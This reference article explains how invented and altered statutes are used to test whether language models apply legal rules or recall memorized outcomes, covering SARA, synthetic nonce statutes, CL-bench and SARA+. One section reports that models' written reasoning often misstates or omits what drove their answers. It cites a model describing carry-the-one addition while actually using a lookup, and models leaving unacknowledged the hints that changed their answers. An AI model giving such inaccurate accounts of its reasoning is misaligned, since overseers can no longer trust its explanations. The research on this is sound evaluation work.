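# Invented statutes and altered precedent as tests of whether language models apply legal rules or recall outcomes

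## What tests with invented or altered law are meant to separate

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text how to continue a piece of writing. Many people now ask these chatbots legal questions, and the answers are often correct. A correct answer does not by itself show how the model reached it, because a model can do so in two ways. In rule application, it reaches the legal conclusion from the rule supplied and the facts given. In outcome recall, it gives the conclusion because the same case, or many cases like it, came out that way in the text it learned from.

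For settled law and ordinary facts, applying a rule and recalling an outcome usually give the same answer, and a user may not care which one produced it. But if a legislature lengthens a notice period or a court abandons an old decision, a model that relies on recall will keep giving the old result. Researchers therefore test models on law for which recall is useless or misleading: invented statutes, real statutes with an altered provision, rules that no jurisdiction has adopted, and overruled precedents.

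### Statutes, precedents and the application of a rule

A statute is a law that a legislature has enacted in a fixed wording. A precedent is a court's decision on a disputed point of law, which later courts must follow when the same point comes up on relevantly similar facts. Most court cases produce no precedent because the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. The binding part of a precedent is its holding, the proposition of law for which the case is authority, and not the judge's other remarks.

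Judgments seldom state their holding in a ready formula, so readers usually have to work it out. Even when a court does write one, later courts need not treat the exact wording as binding. In the encyclopedia's example, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although the drinker had no contract with it. That holding could cover beverages, everything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless.

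In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, a court must generally follow a binding decision even if it thinks the decision wrong. Some courts have a limited power to overrule an earlier decision, which means declaring that courts should no longer follow it as precedent. A federal trial judge in the United States cannot overrule the court of appeals for the circuit. An appeal court that overrules itself must at least regard its earlier decision as wrong, and usually as plainly wrong. A court that merely distinguishes a precedent points to some difference in the facts and leaves the precedent standing. After an overruling, the old judgment stays in the law reports, along with whatever lawyers wrote about it while it was good law, so a model may well learn the overruled rule from far more text than the current one.

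Civil-law systems rely more on statutes than common-law systems do. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests on Taiwanese law, describes civil-law judges as applying abstract statutory rules directly to the case. Comparison with precedents matters less in these systems, at least in examinations, and the exact wording of the statute matters a great deal. Statutes are also easier to use in tests than precedents, whatever the legal system. A researcher who changes a number in a statute can list the cases that now come out differently, but one who changes a holding must first decide how broadly it applies.

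American lawyers often break the application of law into four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal tasks for language models, illustrates the steps with a company called BusinessMart that is sued in federal court. BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas, has a factory in Florida, and has its chief executive and board in California. The issue is where the company has its principal place of business. The rule, from the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, is that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct and control it. Applying the rule means recognizing that the location of the chief executive and board matters and that the locations of the sales and the factory do not. The conclusion is that BusinessMart's principal place of business is in California.

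LegalBench has separate tasks for rule-recall, in which the model must state the rule. Recalling a rule is legitimate and differs from recalling an outcome. A lawyer who knows *Hertz* by heart still has to apply it by finding where the company's officers are. Answering "California" because the companies in such exercises tend to be Californian skips that step.

Guha and colleagues test conclusions by putting the rule into the prompt (the text that the model receives) and scoring only the outcome. In one item, Alice sells her bike to Bob for $50, and the model must decide whether the Uniform Commercial Code or the common law of contracts governs the contract. The prompt includes the rule that the code governs sales of movable goods, so the correct answer is the code. But small sales of everyday goods are common examples in contract-law teaching, and a model could probably give that answer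 with the rule deleted from the prompt. Supplying the rule therefore allows the model to apply it but does not guarantee that it does.

### What a model may have read already

During training, software adjusts the model's weights, a vast set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. For large commercial models, the training data, meaning the text the model learns from, almost certainly includes statutes, published judgments, textbooks and worked exam answers, though developers rarely publish what the data contains.

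Contamination is the presence in the training data of test items, or of material that gives away their answers. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) cite an early example from programming in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*. The original GPT-4 had training data up to September 2021. It solved most of the puzzles that the competition website Codeforces had published before then and failed on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had at least partly memorized solutions. But a model that does equally well on old and new questions may still have seen the new ones, because a developer can add later material when adjusting the model. This can happen by accident if users have typed exam questions into the chatbot.

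Contamination does not require an exact copy either. Kapoor and colleagues describe memorization as a spectrum. They argue that the training data are so large that they inevitably include problems close to almost any exam question, so a model can answer with much shallower reasoning than a human candidate would need. Law is prone to this because the same few disputes between landlords and tenants recur in judgments, advice columns and textbooks.

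Outcome recall is thus broader than memorization in the copyright sense. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), written for lawyers, uses "memorization" for cases where a model's weights encode all or part of a specific work. A model might not have stored any judgment word for word and still have learned that tenants who give more than a month's notice tend to win.

Researchers in machine learning have a definition that comes nearer to the question here. Zhang and colleagues proposed it in 2023 under the name counterfactual memorization, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it. Take many models, each trained on a different random part of the data. For a given item x, compare the models that saw x in training with those that did not:

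mem(x) = average accuracy on x with x in the training data − average accuracy on x without it

If models trained on an item do much better on it than models trained without it, their success comes from exposure to that item. This is hard to measure for a legal question because outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model dozens of times, and because removing the question would leave similar ones in the training data. With an invented statute, the researcher instead writes an item that no model can have trained on, which is a rough substitute for training a model without the item.

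When a model answers a real case correctly under unaltered law, it may have applied the rule or recalled the outcome, and the answer fits both explanations equally well. Chen and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier study of Taiwanese law, which compared training methods by their final scores. They say it is hard to tell from those scores whether a model grasps legal logic or matches patterns from a memorized corpus.

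Most current models can write out steps before they answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought, but these need not be the steps that produced the answer, so reading them may not show whether a model applied a rule or recalled an outcome. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, including an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, together with features that did the addition. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. According to the review, a model could also write plausible legal reasoning that masks biases from its training data.

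Models differ widely in how often their written reasoning omits something that affected the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions for 12 reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it in their reasoning ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The reasoning is therefore worth reading, but it cannot settle whether a model applied the rule or recalled the outcome. A model would write "The statute requires 30 days, the tenant gave 40, the notice is valid" after comparing the numbers, but it might also write this after recalling that such tenants win.

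### A notice period of 30 days, changed to 45

Suppose a lease law requires tenants to give at least 30 days' notice before leaving. A researcher changes 30 to 45, gives the model the altered text, and asks whether a particular tenant's notice is valid.

If the original law requires 30 days' notice and the altered law requires 45, the outcome changes only for notices of 30 to 44 days. A tenant who gave 40 days is therefore an outcome-changing case, because the notice is valid under the original law and invalid under the altered one. A tenant who gave 20 days fails under both laws, and a tenant who gave 60 satisfies both. A model that ignored the altered text would still get those two cases right, so they can't be used to detect recall.

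The overall score on an altered statute can therefore mislead badly. If the alteration changes the outcome of one case in five, a model that knows the old law perfectly and relies on it entirely will score 80%. The cases whose outcome stays the same serve as a control. If a model does worse on the 20-day and 60-day tenants after the alteration, something about the altered text is causing difficulty, because the correct answers for those tenants have not changed.

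The direction of the change also matters. If the notice period is raised from 30 days to 45, the right answer in every outcome-changing case is "invalid", and a model that habitually answers "invalid" would get full marks on those cases without reading anything. A careful researcher would also lower the period in some items, say to 15 days. Notices of 15 to 29 days then become valid, so a model with that habit would get them wrong.

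Wrong answers are ambiguous too. A model that accepts the 40-day notice may be repeating how such cases came out, or it may have remembered the 30-day rule and applied it correctly to a case that rule no longer governs. An error caused by a remembered rule that contradicts the supplied one is called interference. The lease example cannot separate interference from recall of outcomes because both produce "valid", so the wrong answer shows only that the model relied on remembered law over the text in the prompt.

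### A model with two processes

A little algebra makes the logic of these tests more exact. The following model is this reference's own illustration, with made-up scores. Let r be the share of answers that the language model takes from recall, and assume that recalled answers are always right under the original law. Let a be its accuracy when it applies the rule. On yes-or-no questions about the original law, accuracy is

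r + (1 − r)a

In outcome-changing cases every recalled answer is wrong, so accuracy is only

(1 − r)a

The difference between the two scores is r, the share of items the model answers by recall. If a language model gets 95% on the original items and 75% on the outcome-changing ones, then r = 0.20, and its accuracy when it applies the rule is a = 0.75/0.80, or about 0.94. On invented law of equal difficulty, the model would have no outcomes to recall and would have to apply the rule every time, so it should score about 94%.

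On these figures, the model is rather good at applying rules, and it gets a quarter of the altered cases wrong mainly because it does not always apply the rule it has. The figures are rough, because with 100 independent items of each kind, sampling error alone would leave r anywhere between about 0.10 and 0.30.

Psychologists have used this kind of reasoning to study people for decades. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, describes how Larry Jacoby tried to separate deliberate recollection from an automatic feeling of familiarity. In one experiment, participants read out 40 names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and the experimenters told them truthfully that none were famous. They later judged which names in a mixed list were famous. Participants who had given the first list their full attention were less likely to call its names famous than to call new non-famous names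 famous. Those who had been doing a second task while reading were more likely to call the old names famous than the new ones, because the old names felt familiar and they could not remember why. Jacoby's idea, which he turned into equations in 1991, was to compare conditions in which the two processes lead to the same answer with conditions in which they lead to opposite answers. In the lease example, the original law is the first kind of condition and the 40-day tenant under the altered law is the second.

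His critics questioned the method's assumptions, which also matter here. One is that the two processes work independently. Balota reports that Curran and Hintzman found correlations between the estimates for recollection and familiarity, which Jacoby and Shrout attributed to averaging over people or items. Another is that each process works the same way in both conditions. In the lease example, the outcome-changing cases must therefore be no harder than the original ones. That is doubtful if, for instance, all the changed cases lie close to the legal threshold and the original ones do not.

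The two-process model also assumes that each answer comes wholly from recall or wholly from application. This may be wrong, because Claude 3.5 Haiku used both a lookup and a calculation to add 36 and 59. If legal answers arise in a similar way, r at best summarizes how strongly remembered law influences the answers, and no particular fifth of them can be classed as recalled.

Even without mixing, the order of the two processes matters. *ABrox*, a paper on statistical software, describes both orders for a task in which people must quickly tell guns from tools. In one, the automatic response comes first and deliberate control operates only in its absence, as in the lease model above. In the other, control comes first and the automatic response fills in when control fails. *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation*, a study of how people take another's visual perspective,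 gives the equations for this second order. The probability of successful control is accuracy where the processes agree minus the error rate where they conflict, which is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 with the scores above. On invented law, the model would then apply the rule successfully in 70% of cases and guess in the rest. Guesses on yes-or-no questions are right half the time, so it would score 85%.

Invented law can therefore help distinguish between three explanations of the drop from 95% to 75%, as well as confirm an estimate. If the researcher matches the invented items in difficulty to the outcome-changing cases, each explanation implies a different result on the invented items.

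| Explanation of the drop | Expected score on invented law |
|---|---|
| Recall comes first and displaces application | about 94% |
| Application comes first and recall fills the gaps | 85% |
| No recall; the outcome-changing cases are simply harder | 75% |

The matching is essential because, if the invented items were only as hard as the original ones, the expected result without any recall would be 95%, which a test of ordinary size could not distinguish from 94%.

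A failed prediction would mean that at least one assumption is wrong, but it would not by itself refute outcome recall. The size of the error gives some idea which one. A score near 85% would suggest that the language model relies on memory where it cannot apply the rule, so its results on familiar law overstate its ability to apply rules. A score near 75% would suggest that the invented items were harder than the real ones, and r = 0.20 would be an artefact. A score clearly above 95% would mean that the invented items were easier, since recall is assumed to help only on the original law. Scores in between would be hard to interpret, and with a real system the most likely result is perhaps a mixture of these causes.

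### Absent memory and contradicted memory

Invented law and altered law differ in how they affect recall. When a statute is invented, the model has no remembered outcomes to draw on. Researchers may also use nonce terms, made-up words such as "portle", so that no remembered meaning can help. A 2023 experiment with synthetic statutes tested models on law of this kind. A low score on such a test means that the model has trouble applying the rule, or perhaps just reading it. A high score means that it can apply a rule when it has no remembered answer, but does not show whether it would do so when it has one.

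Under altered law, the answer a model can recall from the original law is wrong. A model that handles an invented statute well may therefore still wrongly pass the 40-day tenant. The model with r = 0.20 does so in a quarter of such cases, mostly because of recall. A model with no recall and mediocre application would do equally badly on original, altered and invented law of the same difficulty, but a researcher who looked only at its errors on the altered statute might blame memory for them. Overruled precedents and real amendments also make a recalled answer wrong, but a model may have read about the change as well as the old rule.

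Tests with invented law and tests with altered law can overlap, because an invented statute may resemble real law. A similar problem arises in the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They are slow when the word "red" appears in blue and quick when it appears in red, and a neutral item is supposed to show their speed when the word neither helps nor hinders them. Balota notes that the measured help and hindrance vary with the choice of neutral item, such as an unrelated word or a row of symbols. An invented statute serves as the neutral item in legal testing. If it concerns tenants, leases and a notice period of 45 days, a model may draw on everything it has learned about ordinary leases, and the statute then contradicts what the model remembers. Even a statute about portles stays unfamiliar only as long as its answers do not leak into the training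 data.

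## Statutes invented from scratch

The 2023 experiment with synthetic statutes grew out of doubts about an earlier test on real tax law. For *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020), Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took nine sections of the US tax code, on matters such as marital status, dependents, deductions and the federal unemployment tax. They cut highly specific provisions, such as those on the employment of sailors, and made sure the rest referred only to one another. They then wrote 376 short cases and called the whole set SARA, for StAtutory Reasoning Assessment.

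Of these cases, 276 have a yes-or-no answer. They come in pairs, and a given subsection applies to only one case in each pair. Section 7703(a)(2), for example, treats people who are legally separated under a divorce decree as unmarried. If Alice and Bob married in 2012 and separated under such a decree in 2017, the subsection does not apply to Alice for 2012. In the other 100 cases, the answer is the amount of tax someone owes.

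Holzenberger and colleagues also translated the statutes and cases by hand into Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from stated rules and facts. The Prolog version gets every case right, so the answers follow from the supplied text, the facts and a few everyday assumptions, for instance that a marriage ends when a spouse dies.

### Why GPT-3's score on SARA was hard to interpret

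Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, gave 100 of the yes-or-no cases to text-davinci-003, then OpenAI's most capable GPT-3 model. They tried ten kinds of prompt. The best was a zero-shot prompt (one without worked examples), which scored 71%, against 59% for the best earlier system and 50% for giving the same answer every time. Without the text of the statute, the same prompt scored 38%.

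The 33-point drop is some evidence that the model was using the statute, but the results from other prompts make it less convincing. With ten worked examples, GPT-3 scored 57% whether or not the prompt included the statute, and with one four-example prompt it did slightly better without the statute (53%) than with it (48%). Each score is based on 100 cases and has a margin of about eight points either way, and 71% was the highest of ten scores. The 38% is also odd, because a model that was guessing should get about half the answers right.

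GPT-3 could also already recognize these provisions. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave it the text of each SARA section without its number, it named the exact source of eight of the nine, compared with only 13% of 530 sections picked at random from the whole US Code. The researchers' explanation is that the training data probably discussed SARA's sections at length, because they are central to individual tax returns.

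GPT-3's knowledge of the real code was patchy, however. In one case where it was not given the statute, it wrote that section 152(d)(2)(A) covers a brother or sister "by whole or half blood". That provision covers children and their descendants, and the next one covers brothers and sisters. Such memory could help with some SARA cases and interfere with others, especially where the edited text differs from the real code. The researchers knew of no way to measure how much it had affected the score, so they wrote a program that produces statutes no model can have seen.

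### How the program builds a statute

Every provision in these synthetic statutes is a definition of the form

A ⇒ B

which means that anything that is an A is also a B. Real statutes contain many such definitions. Section 152(a)(1) of the tax code, for instance, makes every "qualifying child" a "dependent". The program chains the definitions into a tree, and two numbers fix its size. Width is how many kinds of thing fall directly under each defined term. Depth is how many definitions one may have to apply in a row to get from the bottom of the tree to the top. A statute of width w and depth d has wᵈ terms at the bottom and (wᵈ − 1)/(w − 1) terms that need defining. The smallest in the experiment, 2-wide and 2-deep, has four bottom terms and three definitions, while a 3-wide, 3-deep statute has 27 bottom terms and 13 definitions.

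The program fills the tree with made-up words, or with random codes such as "m55" in a second version, and numbers the provisions in the style of the US Code. It then adds one fact about a named person and one question about whether a specific subsection applies to that person. The model first gets a prompt ending with "Let's think step by step", then a follow-up prompt for a yes-or-no answer. The right answer is "yes" for half the questions, so guessing scores 50%.

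One of the smallest statutes is section 1001, which defines a "rolang":

- Subsection (a): a rolang is any soultratessly or any parkinse.
- Subsection (b): a soultratessly is any oxideney or any chastiles.
- Subsection (c): a parkinse is any portle or any frestes.

The stated fact is that Alexis is a portle, and the question is whether section 1001(b) applies to her. Subsection (c) makes her a parkinse, and subsection (a) then makes her a rolang. Subsection (b) concerns only oxideneys and chastiles, and nothing indicates that she is either, so the right answer is no. A portle could also be an oxideney, so the answer depends on assuming that the stated facts are all the relevant ones, as lawyers normally do with hypothetical cases.

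GPT-3 restated all three definitions correctly. It then wrote that since Alexis is a portle, section 1001(b) is applicable to her.

### Weak reasoning or an unclear question

The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on statutes of different sizes. The last column is for prompts with two worked examples, which the researchers tried only with nonce terms.

| Size of statute | Nonce terms, zero-shot | Random codes, zero-shot | Nonce terms, two examples |
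|---|---|---|---|
| 2-wide, 2-deep | 78% | 78% | 100% |
| 3-wide, 2-deep | 70% | 68% | 98% |
| 4-wide, 2-deep | 69% | 66% | 97% |
| 2-wide, 3-deep | 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 3-wide, 3-deep | 75% | 70% | 81% |

Blair-Stanek and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 performs poorly even on very simple statutes. They reported no scores for human readers, but a careful person would presumably answer nearly all the questions about the smallest statutes correctly. The made-up words do not seem to explain the errors, because using random codes instead gave much the same results.

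Statutory layout does not explain GPT-3's errors either. The program also wrote each statute's definitions as numbered plain sentences, with questions about whether a particular sentence applied. GPT-3 answered 6,537 of 9,000 questions correctly in statutory form and 6,562 in sentence form. On 2-wide, 3-deep statutes with random codes, it scored 77% in statutory form and 66% in sentence form, but neither form had a consistent advantage across the statutes.

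Blair-Stanek and colleagues counted 2,272 errors in the 9,000 runs with nonce terms. In 2,204 of those errors, GPT-3 wrongly answered that the provision applied. (Their accuracy figures imply 2,355 errors, but the difference is too small to matter here.) Half of the questions had the answer "no", and GPT-3 got about half of those wrong. It got only about 1% of the "yes" questions wrong.

The word "applicable" may partly explain this pattern. The program always makes the person a member of the statute's top category, so Alexis is always a rolang and the only issue is which provisions make her one. Section 1001 as a whole therefore applies to her, and someone who took "applicable" to mean "part of the law that covers her" would answer yes to every question and score exactly 50%.

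The effect of wording supports this reading. On the smallest statutes, "Is section 1001(b) applicable to Alexis?" scored 77% and "Does section 1001(b) apply to Alexis?" scored 74%. Five wordings that mentioned the top category scored between 52% and 58%. One of them, "Is Alexis a rolang as per section 1001(b)?", combines a true claim, that Alexis is a rolang, with a false claim about why. A model that responded only to the true claim would wrongly answer yes. Comparing statutes with plain sentences cannot test this explanation, because both versions asked whether something was applicable.

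Two worked examples resolved most of GPT-3's difficulty with the task. One had the answer "yes" and the other "no", and both used a different subsection from the one in the real question. Accuracy rose to 100% on the smallest statutes, so GPT-3 could do the task once the examples had clarified the question.

Besides explaining a word, the examples demonstrated a method. Each quoted the relevant subsection, checked whether the person's category appeared in it, and answered accordingly. For a definition at the bottom of the tree, this method requires only finding the right subsection and looking for one word in it, with no chain of reasoning. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a tendency to say yes from an inability to tell cases apart, offers a rough check on whether the method helped. On the theory's usual assumptions, GPT-3 would have scored about 87% over all the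 nonce tests if it had lost the tendency but got no better at telling the cases apart. With two examples it scored 94% on the same mix of sizes, so the method probably helped as well.

Even with examples, GPT-3 scored only 81% on the 3-wide, 3-deep statutes. In one error, on a slightly smaller statute, it applied the wrong provision. It was told that Nicholas is a "pushotyptopses" and asked about section 1001(c)(2), but it quoted the definition in section 1001(b)(2), which includes that word, and answered yes. Its logic would have been fine for a question about section 1001(b)(2).

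So the zero-shot score of 78% is poor evidence that GPT-3 could not reason with statutes, and the scores with examples are a better guide to its limits. Those scores still leave its performance on SARA in doubt, because GPT-3 scored 71% on nine sections of real tax law and no better than 78% on far simpler invented statutes. Familiarity with the tax code may have helped it on SARA, as Blair-Stanek and colleagues suspected. They cite Saparov and He, who found that GPT-3 reasoned less well the further a subject was from its knowledge of the world. But SARA's questions had a different form, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

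### Looking up a provision

No one appears to have published a rerun of this experiment on a later model, so its scores describe a system that OpenAI replaced long ago. In *BLT*, the same researchers (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) reused the program for a simpler test of whether models can look things up in a legal text. Given a synthetic section, a model had to produce the text at a given citation, the citation for a given text, the place where the section defines a term, or the term defined at a given place. These tasks don't require applying a rule to facts, but a model that fails them can hardly apply the right rule.

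On synthetic sections in prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-3.5-turbo scored between 38% and 83% on the four tasks. Later models did far better, with GPT-4o scoring between 90% and 99% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 99% and 100%. But GPT-4o's scores fell to between 18% and 72% in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

BLT includes the same four tasks on real sections of the US Code, which the models had almost certainly seen in training. This familiarity made no visible difference in short prompts, where GPT-4o scored 91% to 100% on the real sections. In the longest prompts, it did better on real law than on invented law in all four tasks. The largest gap was in giving the citation for a text, where it scored 79% on real law and 36% on invented law. Memory might explain the gaps, but so might the layout of the prompts. The long synthetic texts consist of many definitions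 that differ only in their made-up words, whereas the researchers made the long prompts of real law by combining different sections.

Extra training on 9,900 BLT examples raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy to between 98% and 100% on the synthetic tasks, and from 54.3% to 60.9% on SARA's yes-or-no cases. The gain on SARA is modest, but it fits the idea that some apparent failures of legal reasoning are failures to find the right line of text.

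BLT's results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are somewhat uncertain because both models finished training several months after the researchers put the test questions and practice material online, so the models may have learned from them. This problem is easy to fix for invented statutes because the program can generate an unlimited number of new ones.

### Newer models on SARA

Scores on SARA have risen a good deal, but SARA can no longer serve as an unseen test. In OpenAI's livestream presenting GPT-4 in March 2023, the presenter pasted in tax provisions and a married couple's finances, and GPT-4 calculated that the couple owed $10,597.68 for 2018. In *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) recognized the example as one of their own SARA cases, copied word for word. SARA's answer is $10,598, and the file containing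 it had been public since 2020.

Under the real tax code, the couple owed $6,216.72. SARA leaves out section 1(j), which contains the reduced rates for 2018 to 2025. When the researchers put it back, GPT-4 gave the real figure. SARA's edits had accidentally created a test with altered law, whereas a later set, SARA+, changes provisions on purpose. GPT-4 followed the supplied text both with and without section 1(j). It could have remembered the answer without that section from SARA's file, but not the answer with it restored.

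That was a favourable case. On all of SARA, GPT-4 answered 186 of the 276 yes-or-no questions correctly (67%). It gave an amount for 98 of the 100 tax calculations, and 31 of those were within a dollar of the right answer. In the 22 cases where it was furthest off, the researchers found that every error came from misreading the statutes and none from arithmetic. The most common error, in ten cases, was to deny a personal exemption for years from 2010 to 2017, although the law removes it only for 2018 to 2025. Recent tax advice that the exemption is gone could have interfered, but the 2018 rule is also in SARA's own text, so careless reading would produce the same error.

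*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested newer models on the 100 tax calculations and compared two methods. In direct answering, a model reads the statute and facts and calculates the tax itself. In formal translation, the model turns the statute and facts into a Prolog program, and a separate solver computes the tax. With direct answering, GPT-4.1 got 48 right, o3 56, DeepSeek-R1 74 and GPT-5 76. Formal translation raised o3's score to 75 but lowered GPT-5's to 53, mainly because many of GPT-5's programs did not run. It also cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 24 to 13, since a program that fails gives no answer.

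Some cases remain difficult. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) selected 35 of SARA's tax calculations as especially hard. On these, o3 scored highest, at 44.4% with formal translation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 41.2% by answering directly. With so few cases, each figure is uncertain by about 16 points either way. Neither study can show how much of the progress since GPT-3 comes from better rule application and how much from SARA having been online for years.

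### What a statute about portles leaves out

Nonce statutes avoid that problem, but they omit most of what makes statutes hard. *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2021) breaks statutory reasoning into four tasks. A reader has to find the placeholders in a provision, such as "a taxpayer" and "the taxable year", work out which of them refer to the same person or thing, see how the provision depends on others, and fill in the placeholders from the facts. This can be tricky even without legal subtlety. For example, the taxpayer in section 152(b)(1) becomes the dependent in section 152(a). Alexis is the only person in her case and has only one property, so most of that work is unnecessary.

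The synthetic statutes also lack exceptions. In SARA, 50 provisions contain an exception or substitute one term for another. One replaces "$600" with "$750" for people who are unmarried and not surviving spouses. The synthetic statutes have no negation either, although a single "not" can decide a case. Section 151(b) allows an exemption for a spouse if the couple does *not* file jointly. Given a couple who did file jointly, GPT-4 allowed the exemption and cited their joint filing as one of its reasons.

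Without negation, provisions can't conflict either, because rules that only add a person to a category can't contradict one another. Real statutes often require the reader to decide which of two provisions prevails. To reach $6,216.72, GPT-4 had to use the rates in section 1(j), which displaced those in section 1(a) for 2018.

Vague terms raise a different problem. In *Nix v. Hedden*, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were "vegetables" under a customs statute. The same dispute can't arise over frestes, because the nonce statute lists them as a kind of parkinse and there is nothing else to know about them. SARA also avoids ambiguity, but a nonce statute excludes it completely.

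A statute about made-up things such as "portles" has no purpose. This matters because people judge whether someone has broken a rule partly by what the rule is for. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments that show this, including one about a ban on shoes in an apartment, meant to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the rule but leaves the floor clean, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet follows the wording but dirties the floor. To judge such cases, a model needs to know about shoes, feet and floors, which it learned from the same training data that contains remembered outcomes. A test that includes purpose therefore can't exclude memory entirely.

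### Legal systems of fictional countries

Some newer tests use invented law written in ordinary language despite that drawback, much as American bar examiners do when they set tasks in a made-up state. The largest recent example, *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is only partly about law. Experts wrote 500 long documents containing information that models should not know, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. One kind of document sets out the complete legal system of a fictional country, including its precedents and legal principles, and the model has to decide cases under it. The experts spent an average of about 20 hours on each document and its tasks.

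The researchers also ran the tasks without the documents, much as Blair-Stanek and colleagues had removed the statute from SARA, and a model then solved fewer than 1%. This confirms that the tasks can't be done from memory alone, but it doesn't rule out that memory helps when the document is present. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every point on a checklist, which averages 16.6 points, and many of these presumably concern details that appear only in the document. A model could therefore guess the right verdict from its knowledge of real law and still fail the task.

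Given the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These scores aren't directly comparable to GPT-3's 78%, because random guessing would correctly answer half of the yes-or-no questions about portles but solve almost none of the CL-bench tasks. A model that met each point on a checklist with a probability of 92%, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks (0.92 to the power of 16.6 is 0.25).

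The low scores do not seem to come from unfair checklists. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports a check of about 17,500 individual requirements for CL-bench tasks. The check traced 95.5% of them to the supplied material and found only 0.4% that could not be derived from it. The rest were too short to judge.

Models did much better on CL-bench's "legal & regulatory" tasks than on its "legal advisory" tasks. In the regulatory tasks, the model has to find and apply explicit provisions in a document that resembles a reference manual. All ten models solved more than 29% of these tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. The advisory tasks require professional judgment, such as identifying the parties, weighing evidence and reasoning from principles to a conclusion. Qwen 3 Max's success rate was more than 25 percentage points lower on these tasks than on the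 regulatory ones. This fits the contrast between an invented statute and a full legal problem, but the two groups use different documents and checklists, so one may simply be harder.

Both scores cover more than invented law. Some CL-bench documents are entirely fictional, some are altered versions of real material, and others contain real but obscure or very recent information. The published results do not break down the legal tasks by these types. A model might do well on the obscure material because it saw it in training, and badly on the altered material because its memory of the original interferes.

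CL-bench's error analysis also leaves this open. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the document in 55.3% of its failures and misapplied something in 61.5%, and many failures involved both. A model that ignores a provision may have overlooked it in a long text or followed remembered law instead. Formatting errors, which may have had nothing to do with the law, also appeared in 35.3% of the failures.

Invented rules are starting to be used to train models. *Context-CoT* (2026) describes a method in which a language model writes fictional rule systems in the style of CL-bench, with instructions not to adapt real laws, games or programming languages. Training on these systems could raise a model's test scores without teaching it any of the answers, since the rule systems in the test would still be new to it. The gain would come from practice with unfamiliar rules and might not carry over to cases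 where the model remembers a different rule.

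## Real statutes with changed provisions

Researchers can alter a real statute so that its rule differs from the one the model remembers. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, did this with SARA, the set of tax cases described above. They changed numbers in its statutes and cases, recomputed the answers, and called the result SARA+. They conclude that contamination has substantially inflated leading models' scores on SARA. Their evidence is each model's estimated familiarity with SARA and its scores on the original and changed versions.

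### Picking the original from paraphrases

To estimate familiarity, the researchers adapted a multiple-choice quiz from work by Golchin and Surdeanu. Each question shows a model four versions of a SARA case that differ only in a few words, such as "no other taxpayer" and "no additional taxpayer". The model has to pick the version that appears word for word in SARA, or answer that none does. A model that never saw SARA should have little basis for choosing, because all four versions mean the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the paraphrases, with instructions to make them sound equally like American tax law.

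Models favour some answer positions over others, so the raw scores could mislead. Kordjamshidi and colleagues therefore began with a quiz in which all four versions were paraphrases, to see how often a model picks each position when none is right. They then put the original text only in positions that the model tends to avoid, and corrected its score for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

p_o is how often the model picks the original, and p_e is how often it picks the same position when the original is absent. If a model chose position C 10% of the time in the first quiz and 70% of the time when the original was in that position, κ is 0.60/0.90, or about 67%.

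Scores varied widely between models. GPT-4o scored between 24.5% and 29%, depending on the position of the original, and GPT-4.1 between 30.8% and 37%. Claude Opus 4 scored between 60.2% and 63%, and Gemini 3 Pro between 90.5% and 92%.

Gemini 3 Pro's score above 90% is hard to explain unless SARA's text was in its training data. But κ measures how well a model recognizes wording, and a model may recognize a case without having memorized its answer. The quiz text includes the answer, though, so a model may well have memorized both together. A model may also sometimes succeed by working out which version the others derive from. GPT-5.2 scored 63.7% to 67% at low reasoning effort and 67.1% to 73% at medium effort, and extra reasoning can't change what was in its training data. However, the gap is small and could be chance.

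### Changing the rules, the cases or both

A simplified tax shows how SARA+ works. Suppose a statute taxes income above $10,000 at 20%, and Alice earns $60,000, so she owes $10,000. If the researcher raises the threshold to $12,000, she owes $9,600. If her income rises to $72,000 under the original rule, she owes $12,400. With both changes, she owes $12,000.

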